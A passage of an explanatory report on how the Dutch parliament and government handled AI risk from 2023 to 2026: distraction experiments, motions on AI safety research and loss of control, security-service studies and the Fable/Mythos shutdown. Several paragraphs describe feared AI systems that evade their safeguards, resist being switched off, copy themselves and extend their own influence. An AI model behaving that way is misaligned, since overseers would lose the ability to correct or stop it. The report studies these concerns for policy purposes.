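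Headlines about existential risk made people consider AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the first experiment, people also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, by 0.18 points. In the third, this rise was smaller and could be due to chance. If the distraction claim were right, concern about these immediate harms should have fallen.

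One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests some differences will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop just missed the usual threshold (*p* = 0.051 against 0.05). The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points (*p* = 0.45), which implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the one in the second experiment is unlikely. However, the two experiments differed. Half the participants in the second were British, and each participant rated one randomly chosen statement per type of risk, while those in the third rated them all.

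In every group of the third experiment, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones and rated their impact about equally. Together, the experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the distraction claim, that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about discrimination. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes concluded that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

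Reading five headlines once is not much like following the news for years, and nobody has repeated the experiment in the Netherlands. The rating scales also let people give every danger a high score, whereas a member of parliament with two minutes to speak or a ministry with a fixed research budget has to choose among them.

### Time and money in The Hague

Dobbe's version of the claim was largely about the limited time of policymakers and researchers. In the same *Computable* interview, he praised Van Huffelen but said that members of parliament were asking so many questions about AI that her civil servants had little time to develop policy. If he was right, a question about extinction could delay work on discrimination even if nobody had become less concerned about it.

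The few documents that bear on this do not show such crowding out. On 30 March 2023 Renske Leijten, a member for the left-wing Socialist Party, put written questions to Van Huffelen about the letter calling for a pause. Leijten first asked about the possible disruptive effects of AI on society, and also asked which bodies advised the government on the ethics of AI (Leijten and Van Huffelen, 2023, *Vragen van het lid Leijten (SP) aan de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken*). A letter partly about losing control of AI had therefore prompted a question about ethical oversight. The answers took until 27 June, however, so the questions did use some of the ministry's time.

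Van Huffelen's July letter is similar. Most of its 15 pages cover discrimination, human-rights assessments and a public register of government algorithms, and her reply to the petition takes up about one page. Two years later, the Adviesraad Internationale Vraagstukken (2025), which advises the government on foreign policy, mentioned in passing that some experts see AI as an existential danger to humanity. Its report was mainly about democracy and the rule of law.

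A proper test of the distraction claim would sort all parliamentary questions, motions and debates on AI by subject, from before and after the spring of 2023. A smaller share for discrimination would not prove distraction, because ChatGPT increased interest in AI generally and the number of questions about discrimination may have risen too. For funding, the test would be whether money for AI safety research was taken from the budget for other research on AI and society or added to it. Without such figures, the claim remains unproven for Dutch politics, and the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi cannot refute it there.

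### The open letter of December 2025

On 12 December 2025, a coalition of academics and civil-society experts published *Thoughtfully Shaping Our Digital Future*, an open letter to the parties then forming a government and to the outgoing cabinet. Its eight initiators included Dobbe, Cristina Zaga of the University of Twente, and Olivia Guest and Iris van Rooij of Radboud University. By April 2026 it had 753 signatures.

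The coalition wrote the letter in response to plans for large investments in AI, including the AI Delta Plan. It said these plans often rested on assumptions without scientific evidence, and objected that they would loosen dismissal law, remove intellectual property rights and speed up permits, mainly to the benefit of investors. The letter listed harms including data centres' use of electricity and water, the loss of skills in schools and hospitals, and chatbots that had been linked to psychosis and deaths, but it did not mention extinction.

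The coalition wanted the government to start from a social problem and only then consider whether technology could help. It asked for scientific checks of claims about AI before public money is spent on them, an end to unregulated experiments in public spaces, and more resources for the competition and privacy regulators. It also proposed a public AI council with broad representation from civil society, which others have since campaigned for.

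Barten could support much of this, since he also distrusts companies that want to regulate themselves and wants outsiders to check their claims. The main disagreement is about what AI can do. The coalition wrote that AI often falls short of what is promised and that models have no genuine understanding of people or the world, while the case for extinction risk depends on AI becoming better than people at most things. The coalition's claim that AI is weak gets harder to defend as models improve. Its arguments about electricity, working conditions and the power of large companies do not depend on that claim, and more capable AI could make all three problems worse.

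Some Dutch politicians have addressed both sets of concerns. Laurens Dassen, the leader of the pro-European party Volt, complained in a policy paper that politicians were treating AI as just another promising innovation. The paper, *Initiatiefnota van het lid Dassen over kunstmatige intelligentie*, was before the House by June 2026. It discussed jobs and democracy as well as a global coalition on AI and a ban on systems that are too dangerous.

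## The motions of 2023 and what the government did with them

On the evening of 28 March 2023, the House held two short, consecutive debates about AI, in which members tabled 14 motions, numbered 985 to 998. Van Huffelen accepted the first motion without a vote, and the House voted on the other 13 a week later. Barten later listed No. 986, on AI safety research, among the Observatory's results. Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz of D66 tabled it in the first debate, on the government's own use of algorithms, so it does not appear in the record of the second, on AI in general.

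### The motion on AI safety research

Dekker-Abdulaziz had asked for the first debate because she was worried about TikTok, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid*. She spent most of her two minutes thanking Van Huffelen for a provisional ban on the app for civil servants and reading out a motion on access to personal data. She had 17 seconds left for the second motion and gave no reasons beyond those in its text.

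*Motie van het lid Dekker-Abdulaziz* (2023) noted that AI was developing ever faster and brought both opportunities and challenges. According to the motion, the Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR), an independent body that advises the cabinet on long-term questions, had warned earlier that AI applications should be in line with society's norms and values. The motion called this "AI alignment" and concluded that it required new research, also known as AI safety research. It asked the government to look at how it could encourage such research, for example at the Dutch Research Council (NWO), which distributes public research money.

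She did not mention extinction or loss of control. She also did not ask for money or set a deadline, so a minister could carry out the motion by considering the matter and writing a letter.

She used "alignment" more broadly than safety researchers do, since an algorithm that discriminates against people on benefits also conflicts with society's norms and values. Members who feared superintelligence or another benefits scandal could therefore both vote for the motion.

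Van Huffelen responded in two sentences, describing the motion as a proposal for a study on AI safety and leaving it to the House's judgment. The House adopted it unanimously on 4 April (Tweede Kamer, *Stemmingen moties Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid*, 2023).

Two other motions from the same debate, both by the CDA member Slootweg, also passed unanimously, so a unanimous vote was not unusual that day. One was about telling citizens which algorithms the government had used in a decision about them, and the other about strengthening their legal position when an algorithm leads to a mistake. Van Huffelen had left both to the House's judgment.

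The House supported AI safety research but rejected four motions on high-risk or discriminatory algorithms by Van Baarle of DENK, a small party that focuses on discrimination, and Kathmann of the Labour Party. Critics such as Dobbe might still see their fears confirmed in these votes, but the subject probably mattered less than how much the two members asked for. They wanted a Dutch definition of high-risk algorithms before the EU had settled on one, compulsory safeguards against discrimination, and an obligation for public bodies to register their high-risk algorithms that same year. Van Huffelen advised against all four motions, mostly because she preferred to rely on European rules and guidelines already in preparation. When Kathmann asked for a study of whether teams of experts could help combat discriminatory algorithms, Van Huffelen had no objection and the motion passed.

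### The debate on AI in general

The second debate was about the WRR's 2021 report *Opgave AI*. The government had requested advice in 2018 and received a 500-page report with ten recommendations. The WRR compared AI to electricity and the combustion engine, which had changed society fundamentally and permanently. In its October 2022 response, the cabinet summarised the WRR's view that society was at a turning point because AI had moved so quickly from the laboratory into practice.

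In the committee debate of 25 January, Danai van Weerdenburg of the PVV called the response window dressing and complained that the cabinet had taken a year to produce 18 pages signed by six ministers (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een commissiedebat*, 2023). She asked for the two-minute debate because she hoped the House could force the cabinet to do more.

Her motion of 28 March was therefore about the WRR's first step, a coordination centre for AI. Van Weerdenburg and Van Haga (2023) wrote in *Motie van de leden Van Weerdenburg en Van Haga* that such a centre could bring ministries, regulators and executive agencies together, identify risks and opportunities, and help draw up a broader legislative agenda. They asked the government to adopt and carry out the recommendation, and to report on its progress soon.

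Adriaansens replied that the cabinet shared the aim but had chosen another way to reach it. Ministries already worked together through a new committee of civil servants, regulators through a department of the Dutch Data Protection Authority, and companies, universities and civil-society groups through the Netherlands AI Coalition, which had more than 500 members. Van Weerdenburg answered that she wanted someone outside the ministry who could push the minister when things went too slowly, and that she did not need another organisation either. She said she understood why the minister might not like having such a person. Adriaansens still advised against the motion.

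The House rejected it by 82 votes to 68, based on the seats of the groups named in the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Kunstmatige intelligentie* (2023). The four governing parties and Forum for Democracy voted against. D66, one of the governing parties, could have changed the result alone with its 24 seats. Its MP Dekker-Abdulaziz had herself asked the cabinet about a centre of expertise in January, hoping to "create some movement", but the party voted with the rest of the coalition.

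Queeny Rajkowski of the VVD tabled the next motion, no. 997. She said chatbots had recently told people they wanted to be human or begged people to be their friends, and she cited a newspaper report about a suicide in Belgium in which a chatbot had allegedly played a part. She asked the cabinet to list the harm AI could do to Dutch society, to ask organisations what they were doing to reduce the risks before the AI Act came into force, and to inform the House by the summer of 2023.

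Van Weerdenburg objected to the examples, saying that a user might have told the chatbot to behave like a person trapped inside a chatbot, in which case its answer would show very little. She warned members not to talk as if AI could already think and speak more or less autonomously. She said it might one day, though she hoped not. Rajkowski replied that a chatbot's answers should fit Dutch norms and values whatever the user typed.

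This was as close as the debate came to the Observatory's subject. Van Weerdenburg was right that a strange sentence from a chatbot is poor evidence of a mind. Her warning was about the present, so it does not conflict with concern about future systems. The argument that humans could lose control of AI also doesn't depend on whether an AI "thinks" in her sense.

The last motion, no. 998, was by Dekker-Abdulaziz. She told the House that large technology companies seemed to be racing to release the best AI application, and that the Netherlands was not prepared for the effects on schools and jobs. She considered the government's 2019 action plan for AI badly out of date. She asked for an overall vision of the use, potential and risks of new AI products, including generative AI, which produces text or images.

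Adriaansens left both motions to the House's judgment and called the vision "a very good idea". Before the vote, each of the two members added her name to the other's motion, and the motions were renumbered 1002 and 1003. Rajkowski's amended motion, *Gewijzigde motie van de leden Rajkowski en Dekker-Abdulaziz* (2023), makes the same requests as the original. Both motions passed, opposed only by the three members of Groep Van Haga, a small right-wing group. In July the same pair tabled another motion, *Motie van de leden Dekker-Abdulaziz en Rajkowski* (2023), which asked for compulsory watermarks on some AI-generated material to be put on the agenda of the AI Act talks.

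In the two debates, all six motions that the ministers left to the House's judgment passed, and six of the seven they advised against failed, including the one on the coordination centre. The exception was a motion by Renske Leijten of the Socialist Party on the public register of government algorithms, from which the cabinet wanted to exempt law enforcement. Leijten rewrote the motion before the vote so that the police and similar bodies could still keep an algorithm secret if they gave reasons and let the regulator inspect the algorithm. D66 and the Christian Union then voted for the motion, although both were in the governing coalition.

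Members who opposed the government's line on AI that week usually lost. Their one success concerned transparency in law enforcement, where the House had dealt with failures for years.

### Dassen's motion and the advisory body

On 21 September, during the annual debate on the government's plans, Laurens Dassen of Volt asked the caretaker cabinet to have every ministry analyse AI's impact. *Motie van het lid Dassen c.s* (Dassen, Van Baarle and colleagues, 2023) argued that AI was affecting the labour market, the climate and human rights, and that nobody knew what its future effects would be. The analyses were to cover AI's effects and the government's own use of it, including the consequences for future jobs, policymaking and the way people work.

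The nine signatories came from parties ranging from the radical left-wing BIJ1 to the right-wing JA21. They included Jan Paternotte, who led the parliamentary group of D66, a party in the outgoing coalition.

Prime Minister Mark Rutte did not want to carry out the analyses. According to Computable, he said that they would create a lot of bureaucracy and asked Dassen to postpone the motion until Van Huffelen presented her vision on generative AI at the end of the year. Dassen put it to a vote anyway, and a large majority voted in favour. Because it passed despite Rutte's objection, his motion is a better test of parliament's power than the research motion.

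Rajkowski and Dekker-Abdulaziz tabled one more motion, no. 1075, in the parliamentary year that began that September. They asked the government to investigate whether a Dutch advisory body could help it respond quickly to AI developments that affect society and cannot wait for new regulation. They also asked it to find out whether an existing organisation could do this or a new one was needed.

In April both members' parties had voted against the coordination centre. The new body would advise the government instead of coordinating its work, and the proposal was also much less demanding, since the government only had to study the idea. The House was still asking for such a body two years later, when *Motie van de leden Kathmann en Six Dijkstra* (2025) proposed an independent AI council.

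### How the government accounted for the motions

The cabinet presented its vision on generative AI in January 2024, together with a study by the Rathenau Institute, which researches the effects of science and technology on society. An annex, the central government's *Overzicht moties en toezeggingen*, links the two documents to earlier requests from the House.

| Request | Position before the vote | Result | In the annex |
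|---|---|---|---|
| Encourage AI safety research (986) | Left to the House's judgment | Adopted unanimously | No |
| Coordination centre (996) | Advised against | Rejected | No |
| List of harms and talks with organisations (1002) | Left to the House's judgment | Adopted, one group against | Yes |
| Overall vision (1003) | Left to the House's judgment | Adopted, one group against | Yes |
| Impact analysis by each ministry (Dassen) | Rutte asked to wait for the vision | Adopted by a large majority | Yes |

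The annex also lists no. 1075, on the advisory body. All four motions appear under a single heading for motions wholly or partly dealt with or addressed, so the annex doesn't show whether the cabinet considered any of them finished.

Dekker-Abdulaziz asked for an overall vision in March 2023, and the cabinet delivered it about nine months after the vote. No other motion that year led so visibly to a document the House had asked for. But Adriaansens had welcomed the idea at once and said the government was already looking into generative AI, so it might have written something similar without the motion. The motion probably influenced the form and timing more than it changed the cabinet's mind.

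Rajkowski had set a deadline of summer 2023 for the list of harms, so the list was late if the House had to wait for the vision. Talks with organisations about what they would do before the AI Act applied were also most useful early on, and by January 2024 negotiators had reached a political agreement on the act.

Rutte had suggested waiting for the vision instead of adopting Dassen's motion. The House refused, and the cabinet then counted the vision towards carrying out the motion, although a general vision is not an analysis by each ministry of its own work. If the ministries did nothing more, Rutte got roughly what he had proposed, despite losing the vote. The words "wholly or partly" leave room for further work, but they make it difficult for members to object that the government has ignored them.

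Van Weerdenburg achieved more with a question than with her motion. The House voted down her proposed coordination centre, but after she asked about AI's impact on society, Van Huffelen promised to send the House a study of it. The annex lists this promise as fulfilled rather than partly fulfilled. Although ministers can choose promises that are easy to keep, this one did produce a study by an outside institute.

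None of the requests in the annex mentions extinction or loss of control. Rajkowski's list of harms was broad enough to include both, but the cabinet could have carried out all of these motions without considering either.

### Money for research

The annex doesn't list the research motion, but the government may still have responded to it. The annex covers only requests related to generative AI, and a minister could have dealt with research funding in a separate letter or through the science budget.

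ROBUST, the research programme that Van Huffelen mentioned in her answer to the June petition, is the best-known candidate for follow-up to Dekker-Abdulaziz's motion, but it cannot be a result of the motion because it came first. Adriaansens told the committee about ROBUST on 25 January 2023, two months before Dekker-Abdulaziz tabled her motion, and said that it had started at the beginning of that year. NWO contributes €25 million to the programme, and the Ministry of Economic Affairs added €7.5 million.

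Van Huffelen's answer to the petition suggests how the cabinet understood "AI safety" three months after the House had voted for it. If research on reliable and explainable AI was enough, the government was already doing what the House wanted and didn't need to spend more.

Some of that research may well help to keep advanced AI under control. An engineer who can explain why a system made a decision has a better chance of noticing that it is pursuing the wrong goal. But researchers can also make a medical or financial model more reliable without learning anything about systems that try to avoid correction. Showing that the motion led to new safety research would require an NWO call or grant from after April 2023 aimed at such problems, and some sign that the ministry had requested it because of the motion. NWO selects projects on the advice of other scientists, so even a willing minister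 can only fund a theme and hope for good proposals.

### The Observatory's part in the research motion

Barten had been calling in Dutch newspapers for publicly funded AI safety research since 2022, and in March 2023 Dekker-Abdulaziz, a member of parliament, asked for almost exactly that. The order of events fits the Observatory's claim, but it also fits several other explanations. Some of these explain why the House cared about AI better than they explain why Dekker-Abdulaziz asked for this kind of research.

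The obvious reason for the timing is ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in November 2022 and which was widely known by the committee debate in January. On the morning of the debate, the newspaper *AD* published an opinion piece from Rajkowski and a colleague that ChatGPT had written entirely. Van Huffelen read out the chatbot's answer to a question about the regulator's budget and called it fantastic but uninformative. Rajkowski had requested the debate months before ChatGPT's release. The chatbot made the subject urgent, but it could just as easily have led to a motion about exams or copyright.

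Dekker-Abdulaziz tabled the motion on 28 March, and newspapers began reporting the pause letter the next day, so the public uproar over the letter cannot have prompted the motion. FLI dated the letter 22 March, however, so someone with good contacts there could have known about it earlier. The uproar may have made members more willing to vote for the motion on 4 April, but they hardly needed encouragement, since the minister had no objection and the request was easy to grant.

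Dekker-Abdulaziz cited the WRR, which explains part of her wording. A report by the government's own advisers was a safe authority for a motion that had to appeal to all parties. But the WRR's most concrete proposal was the coordination centre, which Van Weerdenburg took up. The report also came out in 2021, so it does not by itself explain why a member wanted AI safety research sixteen months later.

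Her earlier speeches don't explain it either. In her opening speech for D66 in January, she talked about discrimination, energy use and international rules. In the committee debate of 15 February that preceded the motion, recorded in another Tweede Kamer report, *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2023), she concentrated on the algorithm regulator, the register and the government's eagerness to collect data. Her other motion is easy to trace, because in January she had asked whether the cabinet saw the need for an up-to-date AI strategy.

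Another member, Rajkowski, had already raised AI alignment in the Tweede Kamer two months before the research motion, in the January debate, which Dekker-Abdulaziz chaired. Speaking for both the VVD and the Party for the Animals, Rajkowski suggested "value alignment AI" as a possible solution that could ensure advanced AI always acts on values people consider important. She asked how developers could build this in. The minister, Adriaansens, thanked her for an innovative suggestion and promised to take it into the EU's decision-making.

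Dekker-Abdulaziz could instead have picked up the idea for the motion from Rajkowski. The joint proposal may itself have resulted from the Observatory's work. The VVD and the Party for the Animals rarely make joint proposals on technology, and a few months later Rajkowski and Lammert van Raan of the Party for the Animals sat on the Observatory's panel with Stuart Russell. Barten's team had met several members of parliament or their assistants before the panel. If it had spoken to these two before 25 January, it could have given both parties the idea, which would then have reached Dekker-Abdulaziz through the committee. The known dates allow this but do not establish it. FLI, whose policy director sat on the same panel, or a university researcher could also have given the parties the idea.

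The first certain contact between the Observatory and Dekker-Abdulaziz herself was at the Observatory's second evening at Pakhuis de Zwijger, after the motion. An organiser looking for a politician to discuss existential risk would naturally invite the author of the only motion on AI safety research, even if they had never met.

The wording is the best argument in the Observatory's favour. Few people in The Hague used the English terms "AI alignment" and "AI safety" in early 2023, and even fewer were asking for public money for research under those names. The idea therefore probably came, directly or through a colleague, from someone in the small circle of people working on AI safety. The Observatory was one of the most visible members of that circle in the Dutch press. The lack of any reference to extinction is only weak evidence against the Observatory, because Barten's own proposals for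 the Dutch government were modest, and Meindertsma toned down his petition a few months later to attract more signatures.

This evidence suggests that the Observatory may well have contributed to the motion, but it does not show that the Observatory brought it about. A dated email with a draft text, or an account by Dekker-Abdulaziz of where she got the idea, could settle the question. Even if the Observatory was responsible, it would have secured only one sentence, to which the minister did not object.

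## Motions and questions from 2024 to 2026

In April 2024, a year after the House had asked for AI safety research, Jesse Six Dijkstra tabled a motion that included loss of control among its reasons. He was a new member for the centrist party NSC. Don Ceder of the Christian Union and Queeny Rajkowski of the VVD co-signed the motion. Rajkowski had sat on the Observatory's panel with Stuart Russell.

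### The motion on losing grip

Six Dijkstra tabled the motion on 22 April at a *notaoverleg*, a committee meeting at which members can table motions. Speakers get more time there than in a two-minute debate, so the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een notaoverleg* (2024) contains his reasons. He said that AI could already do a lot of damage in the wrong hands, for instance through deepfakes, but that his party worried mostly about the next generations of AI, autonomous, self-learning agents that people build into their systems and then cannot control because the AI can get around its safeguards. He said such a system could disrupt society even if nobody had bad intentions, and asked what people could still do once the big red off switch stopped working.

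His examples came mostly from cybersecurity. He said GPT-4 could exploit 87% of digital vulnerabilities when given text input, while earlier models had managed none. He wondered how long it would be before malware adapted to its surroundings to avoid detection, and what the government would do if a trusted channel such as NL-Alert, its emergency message service, were compromised. Companies outside the EU develop most of the AI that Dutch people use, so he thought the country needed diplomacy as well as rules.

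The text of the motion is more cautious than the speech. Six Dijkstra, Ceder and Rajkowski (2024), in *Motie van het lid Six Dijkstra c.s*, first mentioned automated cyber-sabotage, mass surveillance and large disinformation campaigns, and then added the risk that people lose their grip on advanced autonomous systems. They made two requests:

- a study of how AI could threaten society and the democratic rule of law, and of which protective measures would suit the Netherlands
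- an international AI strategy, setting out the diplomacy needed to counter the development and use of disruptive autonomous systems worldwide

The second request was more ambitious than the 2023 research motion, whose only request was a letter. Dutch diplomats were to oppose the development of certain systems as well as their use. But the term "disruptive autonomous systems" was left undefined, so the government could choose to apply it to anything from armed drones to a superintelligence.

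Van Huffelen left the motion to the House's judgment, saying the cabinet was already working hard with other countries on rules for AI and would gladly continue. Barbara Kathmann of GroenLinks-PvdA, the combined green and Labour group, then added her name. The new version, no. 1160 (Six Dijkstra, Ceder and colleagues, 2024), made the same requests. The House adopted it on 14 May, by 147 to 3 in seats, with only Forum for Democracy voting against (Tweede Kamer, *Stemmingen moties Digitalisering*, 2024). All four parties that were about to form the Schoof cabinet voted in favour, which made the motion hard for the next government to disown.

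The origin of the idea is harder to guess than that of the 2023 research motion. "AI alignment" had been a specialist term in The Hague, but by April 2024 newspapers had been writing about loss of control for a year, and Six Dijkstra mentioned the Bletchley Park summit, which Van Huffelen had attended. Rajkowski's signature is only a weak link to the Observatory, because she was one of the most active MPs on AI and had signed several earlier motions.

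### The intelligence services' answer

The first request led to a study by the general intelligence service (AIVD), the military intelligence service (MIVD) and the national coordinator for counterterrorism and security (NCTV). They published it in December 2024 as *Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie*. They expected AI to strengthen nearly all existing threats to the Netherlands, because it makes things that used to take skill and money faster and cheaper for hackers, spies, terrorists and criminals.

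The services also took a position on extinction, which the motion had not mentioned. In the introduction they wrote that extreme views did not do justice to the facts, and that AI would "certainly" not mean the end of humanity. They were less certain in the outlook at the end, where they acknowledged that some experts fear AI could take control, either because people leave more and more important decisions to it or because AI systems try to extend their own influence. Such systems would be harder to control if they could survive on their own, copy themselves and adapt. The services wrote that no existing system could do this, but that it was "not entirely" out of the question, and that recent research had found new models could perform some of the tasks involved. They concluded that the idea remained disputed and that the chance of it affecting national security was, for now, very small.

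Even a very small chance matters when the possible outcome is extinction. The services did not explain how they arrived at "very small", and they stated in an appendix that the analysis did not determine how great a threat AI was to national security.

Their evidence about expert opinion is thin. They wrote that most experts doubted that AI with the full range of human abilities would ever exist. They cited the WRR's 2021 report, published a year before ChatGPT was released, and two 2023 articles in the technology publications *ZDNET* and *WIRED*, but no survey of AI researchers.

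They also accepted two premises of the argument for worrying about loss of control. They called it a serious and possibly dangerous shortcoming that people do not understand how modern language models reach their decisions, and they noted that developers can use generative AI to build new AI systems, which makes exponential progress possible. A reader could accept both premises and still think loss of control is unlikely, but would want to know the reason.

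The services probably reached this conclusion mainly because of how they defined the problem. They saw the threat to national security in how people apply AI and what they intend, not in AI itself. This view suits an intelligence service, whose job is to watch hostile states and groups. The services did discuss unintended harm, such as discriminatory decisions and the failure of vital systems, but they attributed it mainly to careless use and to dependence on technology that may malfunction. Six Dijkstra had asked about a system that evades its safeguards without anyone wanting it to, a danger that does not clearly fit an analysis organised around hostile actors.

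### The Clingendael report

In November 2025 the Clingendael Institute, a think tank on international affairs in The Hague, published a second study of AI and national security, Gomes, Aartsma and colleagues' *From Plausible Tomorrows to Prompt Action on AI* (2025). The study, written for the AIVD and the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure (RDI), uses the same six national security interests as the intelligence services had. Despite these links, it was not part of the government's answer to Six Dijkstra.

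In a letter to the Senate of 3 July 2026, *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken, de minister van Buitenlandse Handel*, Berendsen, Sjoerdsma and Aerdts (2026) named the two documents that carried out the motion: the analysis of December 2024 for the first request and the new international AI strategy for the second. The cabinet does not count the Clingendael report, which was published eleven months after the analysis and is better understood as later research for one of the same services.

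It contributes little on loss of control in any case. Gomes and colleagues put artificial general intelligence (AI at least as intelligent and adaptable as people across most tasks) "explicitly outside the scope" of their work. They wrote that all recent breakthroughs were in "narrow AI", meaning statistical models trained for a specific domain. This is an odd description of models that EU law calls general-purpose. The researchers themselves describe AI agents that plan and act independently, and warn that these make AI less predictable. Still, their general view is that "the real risk is not AI itself" but how governments, companies and citizens build it into society.

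The researchers developed three scenarios for the next three to five years by asking whether the Netherlands has access to the best AI and how widely people use it. In the first scenario, freely available models help unknown attackers send a swarm of drones into the port of Rotterdam. In the second, AI agents take over office work and hospital triage while rival powers compete for military advantages. In the third, Europe depends completely on American or Chinese AI after President Trump threatens to cut off its access to American products. Starting from these two questions was always likely to produce scenarios about misuse, disruption and dependence. The researchers did not vary whether people can control the AI.

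The study looks only a few years ahead, so leaving out the kind of AI most likely to attempt a takeover is defensible. But the only other study for the security services gave a takeover a very small chance without a calculation.

Gomes and colleagues, writing for Clingendael, expect that classifying models by the computation used to train them, as the AI Act does, will soon be useless, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If they are right, safety institutes would have to revise or supplement the compute threshold in the Observatory's treaty almost at once.

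### The international AI strategy

The second request took more than two years to fulfil. Van Huffelen agreed to it under Rutte IV, civil servants worked on it under Schoof, and the Jetten cabinet finished it. While the work was under way, the cabinet told its advisory council on foreign policy that it was developing the strategy "as promised" in response to Six Dijkstra's motion. It also presented the strategy as a response to the council's own call for an integrated approach, so the motion was not the only reason. Even so, two later cabinets accepted that they owed the House a strategy, and the evidence of a link between the motion and a government document is much clearer here than for the 2023 research motion.

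*De Nederlandse Internationale AI-Strategie* has three aims. The first is to make Dutch and European AI more competitive by helping companies export and by attracting investment and talent. The second is sovereignty, which means reducing risky dependence on foreign suppliers and securing access to the most advanced models. Only the third, responsible and safe use of AI, resembles what the House had asked for. It includes international standards for safe AI and a stronger international response to threats involving AI.

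Besides cyberattacks and disinformation, the strategy lists related risks such as systems that make mistakes or behave unpredictably, and the erosion of human autonomy. It refers readers to the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review of the dangers of advanced AI. But neither the summary nor the three aims refer to people losing control of AI or to opposing the development of any kind of system.

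The same goes for the main actions in the government's announcement, which the trade magazine Security Management summarised in *Kabinet presenteert internationale AI-strategie*. They include diplomacy in Brussels for effective and workable rules, AI training for diplomats, more European AI capacity, and new coalitions meant to help prevent misuse and strengthen Dutch and European industry.

The House had asked for a strategy against disruptive AI, but the strategy it received was mostly about the Dutch and European position in the AI economy. The cabinet could still say it had carried out the motion, because Six Dijkstra had put the risk of losing control in the considerations and had not defined "disruptive autonomous systems" in the request. He could not object in the House, because his party, NSC, had lost all its seats in the October 2025 election. The parties of the other three signatories,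 Ceder, Rajkowski and Kathmann, still had seats, but none of the three had written the speech about the off switch.

A more charitable reading is that a country with valuable technology and influential partners has a better chance of being heard when it asks for safety rules. The strategy explicitly treats competitiveness as a condition for remaining relevant, and notes that AI develops faster than states can reach agreements and that the many international forums on AI are fragmented. A government that believes this may reasonably start with its own bargaining position, but it risks treating that position as the goal rather than as a way to get safety rules.

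### An independent AI council

At the same meeting in April 2024, Rajkowski complained about the slow follow-up to no. 1075, in which she and Dekker-Abdulaziz had asked the government to look into an advisory body on AI. She said Van Huffelen had welcomed the idea, but no steps seemed to have followed. Van Huffelen promised to come back to it in her next general letter on digital affairs.

On 29 September 2025, seventeen months after asking for an investigation, Kathmann and Six Dijkstra filed motion no. 1403, which asked the government to set up a council of independent experts that would advise on AI's opportunities and risks on its own initiative. They wrote that the government had "a blind spot" for AI and that a council could point out new trends sooner. The motion came one month before the election, under a caretaker cabinet, so the next government would have to do most of the work.

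Supporters therefore turned to the coalition talks. On 21 January 2026 more than fifty professors and other experts asked Rianne Letschert, who was leading the talks, to put the council in the coalition agreement. Marleen Huysman, a professor at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, started the petition with other AI experts. According to VU Amsterdam's *Broad coalition of experts calls on establishing an independent AI Council* (2026), the signatories urged the parties to comply with motions the House had already adopted, and pointed out that Britain, Canada, Germany, France and Belgium already had central advisory structures of this kind.

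The proposal was much more detailed than the motion. The council would have a basis in law, which would make it harder for a minister to abolish or ignore. Its members would come from universities, education and civil society. Companies could share their experience but would not get seats, to avoid conflicts of interest. The council's first subjects would be digital sovereignty, the effects of AI on courts, health care and schools, and "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies can try out new AI under a regulator's supervision.

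Dobbe and the other initiators of the December 2025 open letter had a slightly different council in mind. They wanted one partly to stop the government from spending public money on unproven claims about AI, whereas Huysman's group also hoped it would help the country realise AI's opportunities. Both groups want the council to be independent of companies, but they might disagree about most of its advice.

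For someone worried about extinction, the council's value would depend on its members. The motion does not prevent the council from studying loss of control, and an independent body could do so without an intelligence service's focus on hostile actors. But the experts' priorities for 2026 did not include loss of control, and a council of specialists in law, health care and organisation might never study it unless a member of parliament asked.

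The Netherlands still had no AI council when the experts wrote to Letschert, more than two years after motion no. 1075, and the Jetten cabinet had inherited the request.

### The shutdown of Fable and Mythos

On 12 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic switched off two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after an American decision on export controls. The Dutch government had no advance warning. Anthropic had earlier shared Mythos with selected organisations in vital sectors so they could find weaknesses in their software before attackers did.

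The first response in the House came within four days, in motion no. 2405, *Motie van de leden Klos en Dassen*. Klos and Dassen (2026) wrote that access to AI should not depend on unilateral decisions by other countries, and that Europe and other democracies needed reliable access to frontier AI. They asked the government to take the lead, together with European partners, in improving conditions for developing frontier models, including computing power, research and talent. The motion does not mention Anthropic, but its first consideration closely matches what had just happened.

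This is almost the opposite of the pause that Barten and Meindertsma called for in 2023, though it may be compatible with the later, conditional treaty. More frontier developers would make such a treaty harder to negotiate, since each additional country would have something to lose by stopping. But a Europe with its own frontier models might have more say in the treaty's terms. Judging by his policy paper, Dassen seems to want both European frontier models and international limits.

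A day after the motion, Oualhadj and El Boujdaini, two members for the governing party D66, sent the government a long list of questions. The prime minister and State Secretary Aerdts also belong to D66. Aerdts replied on 31 August, also on behalf of the foreign minister, in *Beantwoording Kamervragen over het wereldwijd uitschakelen van Anthropic's Fable- en Mythos-modellen* (Aerdts, 2026). By then the American restrictions had ended.

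Aerdts confirmed that Europe had no model comparable to Fable or Mythos and that the Netherlands depended on American suppliers for the most advanced AI. But she thought a ban on a single model would have little direct effect on Dutch competitiveness, because enough good alternatives remained and freely available models were coming close to the best. She warned that later bans might have a different effect.

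She was more reserved about new commitments. The members asked her to reconsider the cabinet's refusal to help pay for European "AI gigafactories", which are very large computing centres, and she answered that the market should finance them entirely. She did report that the Netherlands had told the European Commission it was conditionally interested in a French-German project to develop frontier AI. This was the closest her answers came to what Klos and Dassen wanted. When asked how the country was preparing for another sudden loss of access, she said the cabinet would not discuss this in public but could inform the House confidentially.

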